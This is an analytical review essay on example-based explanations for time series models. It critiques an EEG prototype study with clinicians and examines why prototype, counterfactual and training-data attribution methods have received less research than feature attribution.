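Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum*, measured whether medical staff make better decisions with prototypes. The staff had to decide whether a critically ill patient's EEG showed a seizure, one of four seizure-like patterns or something else. Specialists often disagree about this. In the study's data, two raters agreed on the class only 52% of the time on average.

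The ProtoPMed-EEG model compares the latent vector of a 50-second recording with those of 45 prototypes, each of which is a real recording with at least 20 expert votes. Thirty of the prototypes each represent a single class. The other 15 each represent a transition between two classes, because neurologists suspect that seizures and seizure-like patterns form a continuum.

Eight people completed the experiment: a nurse, an EEG technician and doctors from several specialties, none of them an EEG expert. They classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with the model's help and once without. The order of the two sessions was random. Mean accuracy was 47% without help and 71% with it. Every participant was more accurate with help, by 11 to 39 percentage points.

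The researchers chose recordings on which the experts largely agreed and included equal numbers from each class, so accuracy in a real intensive care unit could be quite different. The readers recognised 45% of the seizures without help and only 65% with it.

Practice does not explain the improvement. The study's preprint, *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (2022), lists each reader's results and the order of the two sessions. The five readers who started without help improved from 46% to 73% on average when they had it. The three who started with help scored 69%, then 49% without it two weeks later.

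These figures are little evidence that the readers learned lasting skills from the examples. Without help, those who had already worked through 100 recordings with prototypes did only about four points better than those who had not. With three people in one group and five in the other, that difference could easily be chance. Yet all seven readers who answered the survey believed the session with help had improved their ability to identify the patterns.

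### The examples or the answer

In the session with help, the screen showed one prototype next to the recording, named the prototype's class and displayed the model's probability for every class. The 24-point improvement is therefore the combined effect of seeing an example and seeing the model's answer. If the model was right on 75 of the 100 recordings, for instance, a reader could have scored 75% by ignoring the prototype and always choosing the class with the highest probability.

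Some of the results suggest that much of the benefit came from seeing the model's answer rather than the examples. One reader found the probabilities useful, while another said the system struggled most with finding comparable EEGs. Agreement between pairs of readers rose from 47% to 62%, which could be because they followed the same probability bars or because each reader became more accurate. However, decisions took longer with help, averaging about 32 seconds compared with 25, which suggests that readers did more than copy the answer.

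Medical Xpress (2024), in an article supplied by Duke University, reports that the readers also outperformed people who had used a similar black-box algorithm in a previous study. This comparison is between two separate experiments, so it does not isolate the benefit of the prototypes. Results for the same kind of display can vary widely between experiments. With prototypes alone, people predicted the output for the pedestrian data 79% of the time in the Bergen study of 2024, 66% of the time in a later study and 80% of the time in the experiment with verbal rules. Barnett and colleagues also found their model more accurate than the black-box model they compared it with, so the readers may have done better because they received better answers.

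The single prototype on the screen was also only a small part of the model's reasoning. Barnett and colleagues describe their explanations as perfectly faithful, because the model computes its scores from the similarities to the prototypes. Their full interface displays three prototypes and what each contributes to the score of the predicted class. In their printed example, the most similar prototype contributes 0.392, while the third most similar contributes 0.417 because it has a stronger connection to the class. A reader who saw only the most similar prototype would therefore miss the largest contribution.

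To separate the two effects, an experiment would need one group with only the probabilities and another with both probabilities and prototypes. Showing a prototype without the probabilities would not be enough, because its class label already suggests the model's answer. It would also be useful to compare the prototypes with a fixed chart of one typical EEG per class. If readers improved just as much with the chart, the prototypes would be helping as textbook examples do, and the model's role in selecting them would not matter.

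Research on image classifiers has had similar problems. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the interpretability of part-prototype based classifiers*, write that earlier experiments with people had major faults in their design and in how they presented the task.

### Noticing the model's mistakes

None of these experiments was designed to measure whether examples help people notice when the model is wrong. People can get worse at this even as their overall accuracy rises. Suppose the EEG model is wrong about 20 of the 100 recordings. Without help, a reader correctly classifies nine of those 20 and 38 of the other 80, or 47 in total. With help, the reader correctly classifies four of the 20 and 67 of the 80, or 71 in total. The reader's accuracy has risen by 24 percentage points, but the reader is now right less than half as often when the model is wrong.

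There is some reason to expect this. Håvardstun and colleagues cite an experiment by Ford and Keane in which examples helped people judge correct classifications, but people who did not know the domain still had considerable difficulty with misclassifications. The experiment did not use time series. The heartbeat rules also give some reason to expect it, since a person who becomes more confident without becoming more accurate has less reason to question the output.

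Examples could in principle help with this, because readers can take a poor match as a warning, which the model's answer alone would not give them. The reader who complained about the lack of comparable EEGs had evidently compared the recordings with the prototypes and found some matches unconvincing. To test whether such doubts are useful, researchers could report readers' accuracy separately for recordings the model classified correctly and those it misclassified.

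The display also has to show when even the closest match is poor. PIP rescales the distances for each input so that the nearest and farthest prototypes are always at opposite ends of a 0-to-1 scale. A nurse would therefore see the best possible score beside one of the pictures even if the sensor had come loose and its signal resembled none of the activities. Showing the unscaled distance would at least give her a chance to notice the poor match.

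## Why these methods have been studied so little

Several of the papers that introduce these methods call their field neglected, but not all in the same sense. Zhang and colleagues write that estimating what each data point contributes to a model "remains under-explored" for time series. Eini Porat and colleagues say that global explanations "remain underdeveloped", but they consider local explanations, including prototypes, relatively mature. *From Confusion to Clarity* reports a "critical gap" in benchmarks for prototype methods, which could exist even if there were many methods.

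All three statements come from abstracts that then propose something to fill the gap. Authors have to convince reviewers that their work is new, so these statements are weak evidence unless independent counts support them. Counts can show whether researchers have produced fewer methods for explaining time series models by example than for feature attribution, but not whether they have produced too few, which depends on how useful examples are.

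### What the surveys count

Three surveys that do not introduce an example-based method of their own allow a rough comparison:

| Survey | Methods that score parts of the input | Shapelets | Prototypes | Counterfactuals | Training-sample attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rojat and colleagues, 2021 | 22 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Theissler and colleagues, 2022 | about 30 | about 15 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification*, 2026 | about 40 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

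The first two rows count published methods, and the third counts the methods available in six software packages. All three show the same imbalance. The only training-sample method in the packages is TracInCP, the checkpoint version of TracIn, which was not designed for time series. The software survey left out packages with fewer than two explanation methods and fewer than two evaluation metrics, so code released for a single prototype network would not appear.

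Forecasting shows a similar pattern. *A Four-Dimensional Analysis of Explainable AI in Energy Forecasting* (2025) reviews 50 studies of load, price and renewable generation forecasts. Of these studies, 62% use post hoc methods, most commonly SHAP, a feature attribution method that divides an output among the inputs using Shapley values.

The figure for prototypes in the 2022 review is out of date. Researchers have since published ProtoTSNet, ProtoPGTN, PDFTime and ConceptTime, among others. The number of counterfactual methods for time series has also grown. The 2022 review included four, while *What-If Explanations Over Time* (2026), on classification, and *Counterfactual Explanation for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Exogenous Variables* (2025) together cite at least ten.

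### Old literatures under other names

The strongest argument against the claim of neglect is that the surveys miss most of the relevant work because it is not labelled explainable AI. Theissler and colleagues exclude distance-based classifiers, which already have their own review. They also exclude 11 papers on faster shapelet searches because these did not contribute to interpretability. The shapelet literature is large enough that *A literature survey of shapelet quality measures for time series classification* focuses on just the scores used to choose which candidate shapelets to keep.

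Other work lies outside the usual search terms. The energy review searched for papers with words such as "explainable", "interpretability" or "transparency". It would probably have missed a paper that forecasts tomorrow's load from similar past days and describes this only as a forecasting method. Analogue forecasting in meteorology has the same problem. Delaney and colleagues presented Native Guide at a conference on case-based reasoning, a field that solves new problems by adapting the solutions to old ones. The statisticians who studied influential values in time series in the 1980s wrote about robustness and diagnostics.

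Explaining time series by example is not new, but much of the older work aimed at accuracy or speed, so it does not show that such explanations have been tested thoroughly. Theissler and colleagues note that researchers working on subsequences often focused more on computational efficiency than on interpretability. None of the subsequence methods they reviewed had been tested in a user study. A nearest-neighbour classifier may supply a faithful explanation with every output, but readers cannot tell from its accuracy alone whether anyone understands that explanation.

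Taking both kinds of literature into account, the coverage looks like this:

| Area | State of research |
|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours and shapelets for classification | Large and old, mostly about accuracy and speed |
| Prototypes for classification | Well covered, now including multivariate series |
| Counterfactuals for classification | Well covered |
| Prototypes and retrieved windows for forecasting | Growing, though most work on retrieval aims at accuracy |
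| Influence scores for cleaning or selecting training data | A handful of recent methods |
| Tracing a single forecast to training data | Nearly empty |
| Retraining tests of such explanations | Nearly empty |
| Irregularly sampled series | Nearly empty |

In 2022, Theissler and colleagues found only a few subsequence and instance-based methods for multivariate series. More prototype methods for these series have appeared since then, but training-sample attribution methods are still scarce. ChInf is one of the few that treat channels separately.

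Irregular sampling is common in hospitals, where a nurse may take one blood pressure reading after ten minutes and the next after four hours. Standard DTW matches readings by their position in the list, so it ignores the time between them. *Towards Explainable Deep Clustering for Time Series Data* (Schlegel, Tavares and Seidl, 2025) reports limited support for irregularly sampled series in the neighbouring field of deep clustering, which groups series with neural networks.

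### Tools from image research

If example-based methods have been studied less than feature attribution, the reason cannot be a problem that hampers both equally. Counterfactual methods also show the reader a second series, yet they have grown, so an explanation should account for their growth too.

The influence of image research is the explanation that passes this test best. All the post hoc methods for convolutional networks that Rojat and colleagues describe came from computer vision. Theissler and colleagues suspect that explainable AI as a whole is biased towards images, partly because large image datasets are easy to obtain. Only 16 of the 51 methods in *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification* were explicitly made for time series. Quantus, the most popular of the six packages on GitHub, offers 26 methods, none of them specific to time series.

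Feature attribution is also easy to transfer. To test the importance of part of a heartbeat, a program needs only the model, the heartbeat and a replacement for that part. A neighbour search also needs an archive and a suitable distance measure, and influence estimates need the training data.

Image research has also produced example-based methods, and time series researchers have borrowed some of them. Gee and colleagues adapted the prototype network of Li and colleagues within two years. Quantus already includes TracInCP alongside attribution methods, yet few people seem to have used it on time series. The tools' origin in image research therefore explains why feature attribution is so common better than it explains why example-based methods are so little studied.

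Eini Porat and colleagues note that existing methods for summarising a model by examples rely on class labels or, in reinforcement learning, on estimates of future reward, and that a load forecaster provides neither. This helps to explain why example-based explanation has been studied less for forecasting than for classification, but not why it is less common than feature attribution within classification.

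### Signals that need expert reading

Rojat and colleagues suggest that time series have received less attention than images and text because people cannot understand them at first sight, and that this might also explain why so many methods highlight parts of the input. The first suggestion is plausible, but the second is doubtful because a heatmap over an unreadable curve is also hard to interpret.

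*Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification* illustrates this with a classifier that tells female from male speakers by how they say the word "nine". In the sound wave, the highlighted points are scattered across the peaks. When the recording is converted to frequencies, the highlights concentrate in the typical pitch range of each sex. An example might be easier to understand than either display, because a listener could play two recordings and compare them.

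The difficulty of reading raw signals should have led researchers to use examples more often, at least where the examples come with a diagnosis or can be played aloud, so it is probably not the main reason these methods have been studied so little. The need for experts helps explain the shortage of user studies, because testing ECG explanations requires cardiologists, while almost anyone can judge an explanation that highlights part of a photograph. Of the 31 methods that Rojat and colleagues list, 27 are aimed at developers.

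### No right answer to compare with

Explanations by example are harder to evaluate than feature attributions, which has probably slowed the development of benchmarks. To test a feature attribution method, researchers can build a synthetic series in which only steps 20 to 40 determine the class, then check whether the method highlights those steps. But two cardiologists may reasonably disagree about which past heartbeat a model should present as the most similar. *From Confusion to Clarity* cites an analysis of 17 evaluation toolkits in which only Quantus supported time series, and its three metrics for prototypes focused on images.

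The lack of benchmarks may hold back research in the long run. Theissler and colleagues credit the shared archive that Keogh and others built with inspiring research on time series algorithms and making it more rigorous. Explanation methods have no comparable collection of real series with known correct explanations.

But a lack of ground truth has evidently not stopped researchers from publishing feature attribution methods. All the datasets with known correct explanations in the software survey are synthetic or follow predefined distributions. In the same survey, two software packages ran Integrated Gradients, a widely used attribution method, on the same 443 ECGs with the same settings. The two sets of scores had an average rank correlation of −0.14, so they did not roughly agree. Rojat and colleagues list no evaluation of the explanations for 19 of their 31 methods.

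The problem also does not affect all claims about an example equally. A developer can, in principle, test a causal claim by removing the data and retraining the model, so the shortage of such tests must have other causes.

### Dependence between training items

Zhang and colleagues suggest that temporal dependence may explain the lack of research on data contribution. The technical difficulty is real, because the usual formulas treat training items as separate, while overlapping windows share time points. This difficulty probably delayed methods that score single time points.

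Dependence between training items explains less of the neglect in the rest of the field. A nearest-neighbour search or a prototype network can work with dependent items, although near-duplicates may take up much of the results. When each training item is a recording from a different patient, the standard influence function applies unchanged, yet published applications to such data are also rare. Künsch and other statisticians began working on dependence four decades before TimeInf.

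Feature attribution has a similar problem. Theissler and colleagues note that SHAP and related methods assume independent features, but neighbouring time points are not independent. García-García, Hidalgo and Sandubete warn that autocorrelation and regime shifts can make standard explanation techniques unreliable for economic series. Energy researchers still use SHAP more than any other method. People will use a method whose assumptions are violated if the software still returns a plausible picture. Removing a day from overlapping windows is different because the analyst has to decide what removal means before running any program.

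### The cost of influence estimates

For n training items and q parameters, Zhang and colleagues give the number of operations for an exact influence calculation as roughly

nq² + q³

For the 8,569 windows of the load record, forming and inverting the Hessian of a linear model with 168 parameters takes about 250 million operations, which an ordinary laptop can do in seconds. For a network with a million parameters, it takes about 10¹⁸, or four billion times as many. The conjugate gradient method solves an optimisation problem instead of inverting the Hessian. This reduces the count to roughly the number of windows times the number of parameters, or about nine billion operations for the same network.

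The amount of computation required is therefore a good reason for the lack of exact influence estimates for large models. It does not explain the lack of work on small models, which are common in forecasting. Zhang and colleagues themselves concentrate on linear models because these perform well and are fast. The computation required also does not explain why researchers have applied influence methods more readily to language models than to forecasting models.

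Retraining time is a more serious obstacle. A full linear datamodelling test requires at least 500 training runs, which take a little over eight hours for a forecaster that trains in one minute, but over 16 months on the same hardware if each run takes a day. Training time can explain why nobody has published such a test for a time series foundation model, but not why there is none for a small forecaster.

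### Undisclosed training data

An outside researcher cannot trace a forecast to training data that the developer keeps secret. The rain-gauge study of Chronos by Yang, Sehgal and Bayati was possible because the model's training files are public. With a closed model, a utility company could still search its own archive for weeks similar to the input, but it could not show that those weeks influenced the forecast. The developer could run an attribution method internally, but outsiders could not check the result.

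Secrecy cannot have caused the imbalance in the earlier surveys, because Rojat and colleagues and Theissler and colleagues made their counts before foundation models such as Chronos appeared, and many of the classifiers they cover were trained on public archives. No published study appears to measure how often secrecy has prevented research on attribution for time series. Secrecy will probably matter more as companies replace their own forecasters with pretrained models from outside suppliers.

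### Showing someone else's record

An explanation by example may show a patient someone else's heartbeat, possibly with a diagnosis attached, whereas a heatmap shows only her own. A household's electricity record can reveal when the residents sleep, work or go on holiday. Even if the company withheld the records, a list of the most influential customers would show that it had trained on their data.

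Only indirect evidence suggests that privacy concerns have held back research. One of the two clinical datasets in the software survey is not openly accessible, which makes any kind of explanation harder to reproduce. Schlegel and colleagues report limited support for privacy-preserved series in deep clustering. Neither finding shows that researchers avoided explaining by example to protect patients. Privacy also does not explain the lack of work on exchange rates, road traffic or regional electricity demand, where the records are public or combine many people.

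Privacy is more likely to limit the use of these methods outside research. A hospital could restrict real examples to staff who already have access to the records, as cardiologists might. It could show patients a decoded prototype or an average of many heartbeats. That would reduce the risk of exposing one person's record, although a prototype that closely reproduces a rare case could still expose that person's. It would also mean that nobody could check the curve against a patient's record.
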